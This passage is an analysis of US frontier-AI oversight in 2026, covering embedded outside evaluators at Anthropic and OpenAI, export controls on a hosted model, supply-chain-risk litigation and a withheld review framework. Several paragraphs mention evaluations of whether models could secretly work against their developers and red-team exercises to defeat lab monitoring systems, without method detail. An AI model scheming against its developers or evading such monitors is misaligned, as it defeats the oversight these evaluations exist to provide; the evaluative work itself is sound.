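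A fair comparison would also have to adjust for how much work the agents did and how good the monitors were:

estimated incident rate = reported incidents / (share detected × tasks run)

Publishing raw incident counts could make the developer with better monitoring look worse. In an invented example, developer A reports 40 incidents in 10 million tasks and detects 80% of all incidents, so its true rate is about 5 per million tasks. Developer B reports 10 incidents in 5 million tasks but detects only 10% of them, so its true rate is about 20 per million. The share detected is difficult to know. One way to estimate it is to stage known misbehaviour and see how often the monitors catch it.

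NIST plans to update SP 800-61 to cover cyber incidents involving AI and may add a second part on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The areas for future work listed in NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) include new resources for model developers and better information-sharing. A shared reporting form with a common severity score would help more with comparing incidents than additional general advice would.

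### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that the access excluded customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question without revealing what was redacted.

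Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists four conditions that Anthropic considers necessary for a good evaluator: expertise, independence, enough access and freedom to publish. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier of a three-tier system, and Anthropic's other evaluators do not yet have all four. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, has a narrower task and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

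In September, Altman promised that outside evaluators at OpenAI would get "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI named four of them in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms below come mostly from the companies' announcements, as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and from the press accounts already named.

| Assessor and host | Scope | Staff and length | Access | Publication |
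|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people; length unclear | Roughly that of an employee, with three exclusions | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can question |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months | Agreed models, periods and staff | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
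| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Unclear | Records and saved versions of the model from that run | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; staff numbers unclear | Selected models, documents and researchers | No results about models used only inside OpenAI |
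| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal workings during training | Unclear | "Deep access", without a public definition | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. METR chooses its own priorities within the run, but OpenAI acknowledged that this scope was narrower than METR had proposed. A second METR assessment, of the systems that monitor OpenAI's agents, depends on an agreement about its scope.

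Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects against rumours and misunderstandings, but it also gives OpenAI some control over evidence that only an employee could provide. Apollo can still tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

Critics said the arrangements fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list.

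Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI could set different terms for each assessor. Different terms make the results harder to combine, though some variation is reasonable when assessors do different jobs. Goodfire's independence is more doubtful because its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers and OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion.

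Even generous access may not allow a thorough review. Researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in spent six days on site and had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as less reliable than human researchers. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Krell still welcomed Anthropic's arrangement as a pilot.

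Redactions also limit what outsiders can check. In METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its conclusion, but readers couldn't check much of the reasoning behind it.

METR's work at Anthropic covers the company as a whole, while its first assessment at OpenAI is closer to a test of one model. Neither has a pass mark. The assessors can report problems, but nobody outside either company can force it to fix them or delay a release.

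METR's publications offer the best basis for comparing Anthropic and OpenAI. METR lists a three-week attempt in March to defeat some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, and a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI that it reported in October. Both found new vulnerabilities, but the first had one tester and the second had two, and the exercises took place months apart. To rank the companies' monitors, METR would need to run the same attacks on both, with equal tester time and access. METR also published pre-release evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Claude Opus 5.5 in September, which are closer to model-level testing.

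### The argument over self-regulation

Voluntary rules can put pressure on companies even if Congress never makes them law. National Law Review argues that the October practices are likely to become a benchmark for whether a company designed and used AI reasonably. After an accident, a court could compare the developer's conduct with the practices, and insurers or customers could ask about them beforehand. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) similarly describes the White House accord as a path towards a self-regulation standard, though one that leaves questions unanswered.

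Lawsuits, however, usually come after the harm, and a judge cannot find a required level of monitoring in a document that does not set one. National Law Review also recommends that companies conduct incident investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, to preserve legal privilege. This is sensible for a company facing a lawsuit, but it could keep the most useful evidence from the public and other developers.

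Company safety policies provide some evidence that voluntary practices spread. METR described the basic parts of such policies in September 2023, and by February 2025 it could list published policies from eight companies, including Amazon, Meta and xAI. The policies did not create a common threshold, however, and OpenAI still rated GPT-5.6 and Astra on its own scale. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* treats earlier voluntary commitments and CAISI testing as a basis for federal rules. This is plausible, but OpenAI would benefit if the government adopted procedures it already follows.

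AI Central sees that benefit as the main problem. It argues that the frontier laboratories already had safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight, so the accord required almost nothing new of them. If Congress later adopted the same four layers, smaller companies and open-weight developers would have to build them from scratch. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson has also described the large laboratories' safety campaign as a way to keep competitors out.

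The accord covers only companies that train and deploy frontier models, so a small company with a weaker model would have no duties under it. A company that can pay to train a frontier model should also be able to afford an outside audit. But a later law could cover more companies, and the signatories will write the standards at their own meetings. Smaller laboratories had already complained in August about the government's secret framework, Nolan reported. Publishing draft standards and inviting comments from companies outside the group would reduce the signatories' advantage.

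Others doubt that the accord will change anything. There is better evidence that outside scrutiny can change what companies do. OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, began testing its monitoring. By October the company was monitoring all runs for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, though the published record does not show whether the researchers' findings caused the change.

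The accord has a weaker record. Altman promised employee-like access on 12 September, more than two weeks before the signing and after Anthropic had made a similar pledge. OpenAI's narrower November programme cited the accord but not Altman's promise. The commentator thezvi reads this as a possible retreat but hopes the pilots will lead to fuller access. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. It would include information on how OpenAI uses test results when deciding whether to release a model.

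## What the executive branch can require without Congress

The outside assessors cannot hold a model back, and the government can do so only if Congress has already given it the power, because the June order adds none. Section 3(c) bars officials from treating the order's provisions on frontier models as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" covering new models. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, pushed for language of this kind, while others wanted to make the framework mandatory.

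The clause applies only to section 3, which sets up the classified benchmark and the voluntary framework. Under the clause, section 3 creates no licensing power, but officials may still use powers they have under other laws. Section 5 of the Federal Register text expressly preserves any authority a department already has by law. Commerce could therefore impose export controls on Fable 5 ten days later without breaching the order.

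Officials need statutory authority to compel a developer. A Just Security article predicted that courts would immediately block a permitting scheme without a plausible statutory basis, and that even a Trump-aligned Supreme Court majority would not readily approve one. The existing laws officials might use were all designed for other problems.

### Export controls on a model that stays on its server

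The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce require a licence to export sensitive technology. Commerce usually publishes a list of controlled items, but it can also send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that it needs a licence for certain transactions. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict chip exports to particular parties in China, often before issuing a public rule. The "is informed" letter of 12 June covered every foreign national, a breadth that Just Security called unprecedented.

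Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. The rule does not apply to permanent US residents.

If Fable 5's weights are controlled, it is probably a deemed export to India when an Indian engineer on a work visa opens them at Anthropic's San Francisco office. It is not an export when a French citizen with permanent US residency does the same. When a customer in Paris sends the model a question, the export status is harder to determine, because the customer receives an answer but never sees the weights or the source code.

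Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguishes three things that Commerce might be trying to control.

| What counts as the export | Whose use it would restrict | Main legal weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign staff who can open the files, and anyone abroad who would receive them | Does not reach ordinary customers, because the weights stay on Anthropic's servers |
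| Particular answers, such as information needed to build a cyberattack tool | Foreign users who receive those answers | Hard to justify a ban on every other answer if the safeguards work |
| Any use of the running model | Every foreign user | Export rules have not traditionally covered foreign use of US software over the internet |

The June letter named the two models rather than particular answers, so the government would have had to defend the broadest theory. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls that theory a considerable stretch. Commerce explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Commerce has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

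The government could answer that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities through distillation. Harvard Law Review compares this to reverse-engineering a program from its object code, the version a computer runs. Such reverse-engineering is possible but difficult, and the deemed-export rule does not cover object code. The comparison helps Anthropic, but the company has complained that Chinese laboratories extracted its models' capabilities through systematic queries, and a judge could take those complaints as evidence that the risk is real. But distillation requires a huge number of queries, so limiting the number of queries would address the risk without cutting off every foreign user.

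In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreign remote access. Rozenshtein treats the bill as a sign that existing law does not clearly cover such access. The bill's passage is good evidence of how the House understood the law, though legislators also pass bills to remove doubt about powers an agency already has.

Commerce's other difficulty was that the military-intelligence rule it cited applies only to a defined set of countries, so a court would ask why the rule justified a ban on users in Canada or the United Kingdom. The rules also exempt widely disseminated software, and Anthropic could have argued that Fable 5 qualified because it was widely available to the public. That exemption seems a better fit for open-weight models, which anyone can download.

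### Why the repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule matters

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which put the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, on the list of controlled items. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, saying it stifled American innovation.

The AI Diffusion Rule had a public threshold that applied to every developer, though it would not have settled the dispute over Fable 5, because it controlled weights and not access to a hosted model. Without the rule, Commerce had no list entry for frontier models and relied on a private letter to one company. The administration promised a replacement, and Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* listed several forms it might take, including a stricter worldwide licensing system. Just Security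 warned that without broader safety rules, Commerce might have only one-off private directives to use.

Commerce's clearest power over an individual model is to control who receives its weights. It has a weaker claim to control foreign use of a hosted model, and export law gives it no direct power to set a minimum level of jailbreak resistance for American customers. Commerce can still get promises about testing in return for lifting a restriction, as it did in June.

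### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Legion, the Anthropic customer that sued on 23 June, asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside. Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Legion also said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and had built its platform around the model.

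The company dropped the case after Anthropic restored international access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Spencer Fane has published criticism of the June settlement, but it represented Legion and is not a neutral observer. The case was dismissed before the court decided whether remote access is an export.

A developer that sued Commerce would also struggle to win by arguing that the agency's decision was arbitrary or poorly explained. The Administrative Procedure Act normally lets courts strike down agency decisions on those grounds, but Congress exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from that kind of review. The developer could still argue that Commerce exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution.

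### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets the president restrict transactions involving foreign interests after declaring an emergency over a threat from abroad. The Treasury's sanctions office already uses it to bar some cloud services to Russia. Officials could try to stop Anthropic from serving particular foreign users or countries under a suitable emergency declaration, but the act is a poor basis for requiring tests of a model before Americans use it.

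A court would first ask whether officials had identified a genuine foreign threat. It would then have to consider the Berman Amendment, which prevents the president from using IEEPA to restrict "informational materials". Congress meant this exception to protect the exchange of materials such as books and films, but Legion argued in its complaint that the exception also covers Fable 5. That argument is plausible for a model's written answers, but less plausible for a working attack program.

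Harvard Law Review also considers an existing emergency order on information technology from foreign adversaries. The order was designed to keep out risky imports, so it is poorly suited to stopping an American company from serving customers abroad. In February 2026, the Supreme Court held that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs, which gave the government another reason for caution. No court has decided whether the act covers access to a frontier model.

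### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to put contracts needed for national defence ahead of other work. It also lets the president collect information from industry. Biden's 2023 AI order relied on the act to make developers report large training runs and safety-test results. That requirement is closer to a model-level rule than anything in the June order.

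On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened a more forceful use, telling Anthropic that the Pentagon might declare the company essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without its usage restrictions. He did not carry out the threat, so no court has ruled on such a use.

A judge would have to decide whether the act only lets officials put government orders for an existing product first, or also lets them change the terms on which a company sells it. The Pentagon would have a stronger case for demanding different contract terms than for demanding that Anthropic train a different model. Using the act to keep a model from the public would be even harder to defend. The act also lets the president allocate goods and services for defence, but banning an ordinary commercial product on safety grounds is very different from rationing scarce steel.

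### Federal purchasing and the supply chain dispute

The executive branch's safest way to set a standard for one model is through purchasing. An agency can refuse to buy a model that has not passed a particular test, but the developer can still sell it to everyone else. The Pentagon went further in its action against Anthropic by trying to control what other companies bought.

The Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that defence contractors could no longer do business with the company. In early March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes. Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts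 and got opposite results.

| | Federal district court in California, 27 August | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit), 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252, a military purchasing law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
| Who can create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the company need a hostile motive? | Yes; good-faith contract limits are not sabotage | No; restricting what the product does can be enough |
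| Free speech claim | Anthropic won | Anthropic lost |
| Due process claim | Anthropic won | Anthropic lost |
| Position in late November | Permanent injunction against the government | Designation in force; Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case |

The California judge, Rita Lin, found very little evidence of danger. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a four-page memorandum as the government's entire rationale, but two of the three challenged actions predated that memorandum. The government had also dropped its claim that Anthropic kept a back door into deployed models. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model and relied instead on its lack of trust in the company.

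Lin concluded that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act weakened the government's case, since a company cannot easily be both essential to national security and a likely saboteur. Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, but found the wider penalties and the reasons for them unlawful.

The D.C. Circuit applied a broader law, FASCSA, which covers the risk that any person may "otherwise manipulate" a product's design or operation. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that Anthropic did this when it trained Claude not to perform certain tasks. The judges considered the effect on the product, not the company's motive.

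The courts also viewed some of the same facts differently. Lin noted that a health agency's trouble with refused requests had occurred on the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix it. HSF Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit cited past refusals in the government's favour even though Anthropic had resolved them. The appeals court also gave weight to Anthropic's ability to train and update the model, but every developer has that ability, so it alone cannot distinguish a risky supplier from a normal one.

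Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, sides with the Pentagon. He accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objects to a critical supplier keeping control over lawful military uses (*AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, 2026). That is a strong reason to choose another supplier, but a weaker reason to stop contractors from using the first one for unrelated work, which was part of what Lin struck down.

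In June, officials wanted Fable 5 to refuse more hacking requests. Under the majority's reading, training a model to refuse a task could count as manipulation, so a stronger safeguard could also make the product a supply chain risk when an agency needs that task done. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could now use the law against American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. A developer could reduce the conflict by making separate public and government versions, as Anthropic already does, but the Pentagon objected to the terms for the government version.

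On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases is a small number to base a prediction on.

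### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection and competition law. It has no general power to approve AI models before release, but it can order companies to answer detailed questions even when it does not suspect them of breaking the law. It used this power in September 2025 to ask seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, how they tested and monitored companion chatbots.

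A similar order could make a developer hand over safety tests for one model. If the developer had advertised safeguards that it knew did not work, the FTC could sue for deception. To win a claim that a product was unfair, the FTC would have to show that it caused substantial harm that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that was not outweighed by the product's benefits. That test fits a chatbot that harms its users better than a model used to hack other people. The FTC would also usually act after release, when a dangerous model might already have done damage.

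### The limits that apply to every lever

Even if a statute seems to cover frontier models, the government still has to overcome several objections. Under the major questions doctrine, courts first consider whether an agency is claiming a power of vast economic or political importance and, if it is, expect clear permission from Congress. Since 2024, judges have also had to interpret unclear statutes themselves instead of deferring to the agency.

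The result could depend on how Commerce used its power. An 18-day emergency restriction on one model resembles ordinary export control more than a permanent licensing requirement for every American frontier model does. The government would also argue that the doctrine should not apply with full force to national security, where courts traditionally give the president more room. That argument is stronger for keeping a model from a Chinese intelligence service than for controlling when American businesses can use it.

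The First Amendment raises a different objection. A prior restraint is an order that stops someone from publishing before a court has found the publication unlawful, and courts rarely allow one. To decide whether the rule covers a model, a judge would have to work through several questions:

1. Is the government restricting speech? The weights, the model's answers and the user's questions could each have a different status.
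2. Is it restricting ideas or a dangerous function? A ban on political answers would be much harder to defend than a ban on running an attack program.
3. If it is restricting speech in advance, does the process have enough protection against abuse?

Courts have not settled whether frontier AI is protected expression. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections regardless. According to thezvi in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, former Trump adviser Dean Ball wants people outside the AI labs to find test cases on the question, and thinks it should matter that the technology is a large language model. That probably should matter, but a court could protect a model's essay about hacking and still let the government restrict the model's ability to hack into a bank.

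*Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case on film censorship, is a useful comparison for the third question. The Court required a quick decision and prompt review by a judge, and it made the censor justify any ban. In June 2026 Anthropic had to seek a licence from Commerce, with no promise of a quick decision. The voluntary framework limits government access to 30 days but has no public procedure for court review if officials object to a release.

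Due process concerns how the government makes a decision, whether or not speech is involved. Courts weigh the harm to the company, the risk of a mistake, and the government's need to act quickly. In the California supply chain case, Lin found a serious risk of error and no urgency that justified punishing Anthropic without hearing from it first. The D.C. Circuit rejected Anthropic's due process claim against the other designation.

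The government would have a stronger claim of urgency for Fable 5 if officials believed that hostile hackers were using the bypass. Courts let health inspectors seize rotten food before a hearing because people could be poisoned in the meantime, but the owner can challenge the seizure afterwards. A developer needs the same opportunity, and enough information about the alleged danger to respond.

### Whether the voluntary system is really licensing

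The argument that the system is de facto licensing does not depend on a formal licence. The Center for American Progress concedes that no single step created a licensing regime, but argues that the export controls made every later request a threat. It compares OpenAI's response in June to the company's decision to sign a Pentagon contract after seeing how officials had treated Anthropic. The think tank believes OpenAI learned from its rival's punishment in both cases.

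Others had reached the same conclusion from the June order alone. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* called the process mandatory in practice soon after Trump signed the order, before Commerce had used any force. By 26 June, Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had added that even the administration did not seem to know what a developer had to do to get a Mythos-class model approved. A licensing system with unknown requirements protects a company less than an ordinary one, because the company cannot meet the requirements in advance or prove that it has.

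The White House replies that developers remain free to choose, as it did in its denial over GPT-5.6. But *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cites two people familiar with the matter who told CNBC that the administration had begun dictating which organisations could use new frontier models. Both accounts could be literally true if officials approve the early users but do not formally approve the release.

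The Congressional Research Service treats the right to refuse as a possible weakness of the system, because important models could go untested if their developers opted out. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) says developers could apparently release a model despite the government's concerns, but expects them to fear legal and financial retaliation if they do. The right to refuse gives a company little protection if using it could mean losing its main product.

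The case for the government's use of force is stronger in an emergency. If officials discover that a public model can shut down hospitals, they cannot wait for Congress to write a law. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, accepts the need for a response but criticises the choice between informal pressure and an export ban, and wants a standard evaluation and remedies that fit the problem. The free-market R Street Institute, in *The Fable Fiasco*, asks whether the government can now switch off a model every time somebody finds a flaw. Every model has flaws, so the threshold for using an emergency power needs to be higher than the discovery of one.

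In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court treated informal government pressure as an unlawful prior restraint. A Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of titles it considered objectionable and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution, though they were formally free to ignore the lists. A developer could make a similar argument about a release request if it could show that officials had threatened it. It would still need to persuade a judge that the model, or the part officials wanted to restrict, deserved the same protection as a book.

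On the public evidence, the licensing description fits the Mythos-class releases in summer 2026 better than "voluntary" does. Anthropic faced export controls within hours of refusing a request, while OpenAI agreed to one and waited for the administration to say it was satisfied. These two cases do not show that every frontier developer must now ask permission. A clearer test would be a company that declined early access, released a similar model and suffered no penalty, but nobody has reported such a case.

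*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) identified a more basic problem in October: it was still unclear who had access to the framework. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two pieces are not independent support for the licensing argument. Whatever the merits of that argument, a company that cannot read the framework does not know what it would be agreeing to or refusing.

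### What a statute would add

Congress could give officials a clear emergency power and limit how they use it. The Brennan Center wants Congress to consider creating and funding an independent body to test and perhaps license models. Days before Commerce restricted Fable 5, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a government power to block dangerous models. Rozenshtein quotes him as also wanting "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". A company can consistently support such a power and oppose how officials acted in June.

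Congress could require earlier court review, for example by limiting emergency restrictions to 14 days unless a judge extends them. Under that rule, Commerce could still have acted against Fable 5 on 12 June, but it would have had to explain the danger to a judge by 26 June to keep the restriction in place. Anthropic could have presented its tests of weaker models, and Commerce could have shown any secret evidence in a closed hearing. OpenAI would also have learned something from the judge's decision about what to expect for GPT-5.6.

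Several bills and drafts deal with parts of the problem.

| Proposal | What it would do | Stage reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Access Security Act | Extend export controls to foreign remote access to controlled US technology | Passed the House in January |
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | Require transparency, independent audits and security tests for frontier systems | Discussion draft in July |
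| AI Incident Reporting Act | Make Commerce notify congressional leaders and committees after a report of a serious incident | Proposed by August |
| Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act | Require evaluations of certain models before deployment | House bill |
| FRONTIER Act and AI Kill Switch Act | Address some of the issues around frontier oversight and emergency restrictions | Introduced by August |

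The Center for American Progress calls the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act early, incomplete attempts. It wants a temporary power to restrict models, and it proposes protections, such as court review, that would apply whichever legal authority officials used. Otherwise, Commerce could avoid the protections by sending another export letter.

By contrast, the Remote Access Security Act would strengthen Commerce's claim over hosted models but would not, on its own, create a common safety test. Congress could close the legal gap that Legion tried to use without telling developers what their models must withstand. A complete law would have to set a public threshold, or name an agency to set one, and set a deadline for officials to decide.

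The Congress elected in November 2026 meets in January 2027. Any bill that has not become law by then will expire, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act therefore have very little time to pass in their current form, though congressional leaders could attach parts of them to a larger bill.

The new Congress can start again, and the Center for American Progress wants it to hold hearings if the old one does not. A party that controls only one chamber could call officials to testify but could not pass a law on its own. Trump can veto a bill that limits executive discretion, and Congress would need two-thirds of the votes in both chambers to override him. A bill that confirms the government's emergency power but adds deadlines and court review may therefore have a better chance than one that removes the power.

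## The unpublished framework and proposals to publish its criteria

The White House has not published its voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, a seven-page document dated 31 July 2026, and Congress has not written public rules for such reviews. Officials went through the framework with a group of companies on 4 August, but in October they refused to give a copy to a nonprofit that had sued for it.

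### What the order makes secret

Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* pointed out that the June order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. Policymakers had expected to see details of the framework, but the order does not require officials to publish it, so the decision was up to the administration.

On 3 August a White House official told Axios that just because things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The remark implies but does not state that the framework was unclassified. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI safety* reported that the White House also argued that national security tests could contain classified information. That is a good reason to withhold the tests, but a weaker reason to withhold a document about how a company takes part.

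### Who has seen it

Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft before the 1 August deadline. But on the day of the briefing, people familiar with the plans told Semafor that those companies and Meta had not yet seen details of the framework. Both accounts could be true if the companies had seen an early draft but not the finished text.

*‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and various smaller companies among those at the briefing. Smaller companies were therefore not automatically excluded, but nobody has explained how officials chose whom to invite. Semafor noted that companies left out of the briefing could face a complicated choice about whether to opt in. The framework is supposed to cover intellectual property and non-disclosure, so these companies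 would have to decide without knowing how officials would protect their models or what they would have to keep confidential.

### Requests from Congress and outside groups

Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration on 3 August to ask for an unclassified explanation of how officials limit access to advanced models, with a classified annex if necessary. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reported that they wanted an answer within 30 days. The senators argued that a "black-box" process could push customers towards Chinese models, because companies that fear suddenly losing access to an American model have a reason to build on one that nobody can switch off.

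In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right urged the White House to publish the framework, in a letter obtained by Semafor. On 14 September the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, demanded a classified briefing for all senators on frontier AI testing, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. Because officials can brief senators in secret, the need to hide a test from adversaries does not explain keeping Congress uninformed. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported on 6 October that Democrats were still asking.

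### The freedom of information lawsuit

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from federal agencies, which can withhold them only under specific exemptions. On 7 August the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, sent requests to ONCD, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls. ONCD replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. By 1 September none of the four had produced any records, and the group sued that day.

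Protect Democracy asked for the framework's text, the terms of participation, the participants' names, and the criteria for giving or refusing access to models, but its *Complaint* (2026) expressly excludes the classified benchmarks and thresholds. The group also asked about GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws, which the White House launched in July without naming the companies involved. The NSA and CISA are not defendants, so even if the group wins completely, it might not get the NSA's own records of which models it has designated.

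The group asked for the records by 30 September, arguing that they would lose much of their value as new models went through the review. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the two sides reached an agreement in September, and a joint report to the court narrowed the request. It is unclear whether the administration had promised documents or only a prompt answer. On 30 October ONCD answered for all four agencies and withheld everything.

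ONCD's letter came with a Vaughn index, a list that describes each withheld record without revealing its contents. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarised the index. Bot Mutiny is a small site, but The Information separately reported the refusal after seeing the letter.

| Withheld records | Date | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
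| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 31 July | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, with discussion of legal authority | 24 May | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI labs identifying trusted partners | 25 June to 17 September | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The most revealing entry is the 28 messages identifying partners "cleared" for access to a covered model before release. The government says the names come from customer lists that companies had submitted. This suggests that developers propose partners and officials approve them, a point the June order left open. Officials sent the messages over 12 weeks, an average of one every three days. The earliest dates from five weeks before officials finished the framework, so they were clearing partners before the rules for doing so were complete.

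The government's only record on the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE is a draft order from nine days before Trump signed the final one. The four agencies may have no later legal analysis, though another part of the government, such as the Justice Department, may have one. The index lists no terms of participation for GOLD EAGLE.

### Whether the exemptions fit

Exemption 1 applies only to properly classified information. ONCD argued that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". That is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, but the official may have been speaking loosely, or the framework may include a classified detail such as the threshold. Officials may also have classified the framework after someone requested it, which is allowed if a senior official takes responsibility. If only one detail is secret, the agencies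 would normally have to black it out and release the rest, but ONCD said that it could not reasonably separate any part.

Exemption 3 protects information that another law makes confidential. ONCD relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects cyber threat information that companies share with the government. That law does not easily apply to a framework that officials wrote themselves, unless the framework repeats something the companies told them.

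Exemption 5 protects privileged communications inside the government, including advice to the president and discussions before a decision. It fits the May draft well but the framework less well, because officials described the framework as complete and went through it with companies. Courts have also held that agencies cannot use the privilege for discussions before a decision to hide rules they apply. The separate privilege for presidential communications may give the government a better argument.

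Exemption 4 covers confidential business information and is the strongest ground for withholding the partners' names. A rival could use the list to poach OpenAI's customers, and a hacker could use it to find organisations with access to a powerful model. But these concerns do not apply to the criteria officials used to approve the partners.

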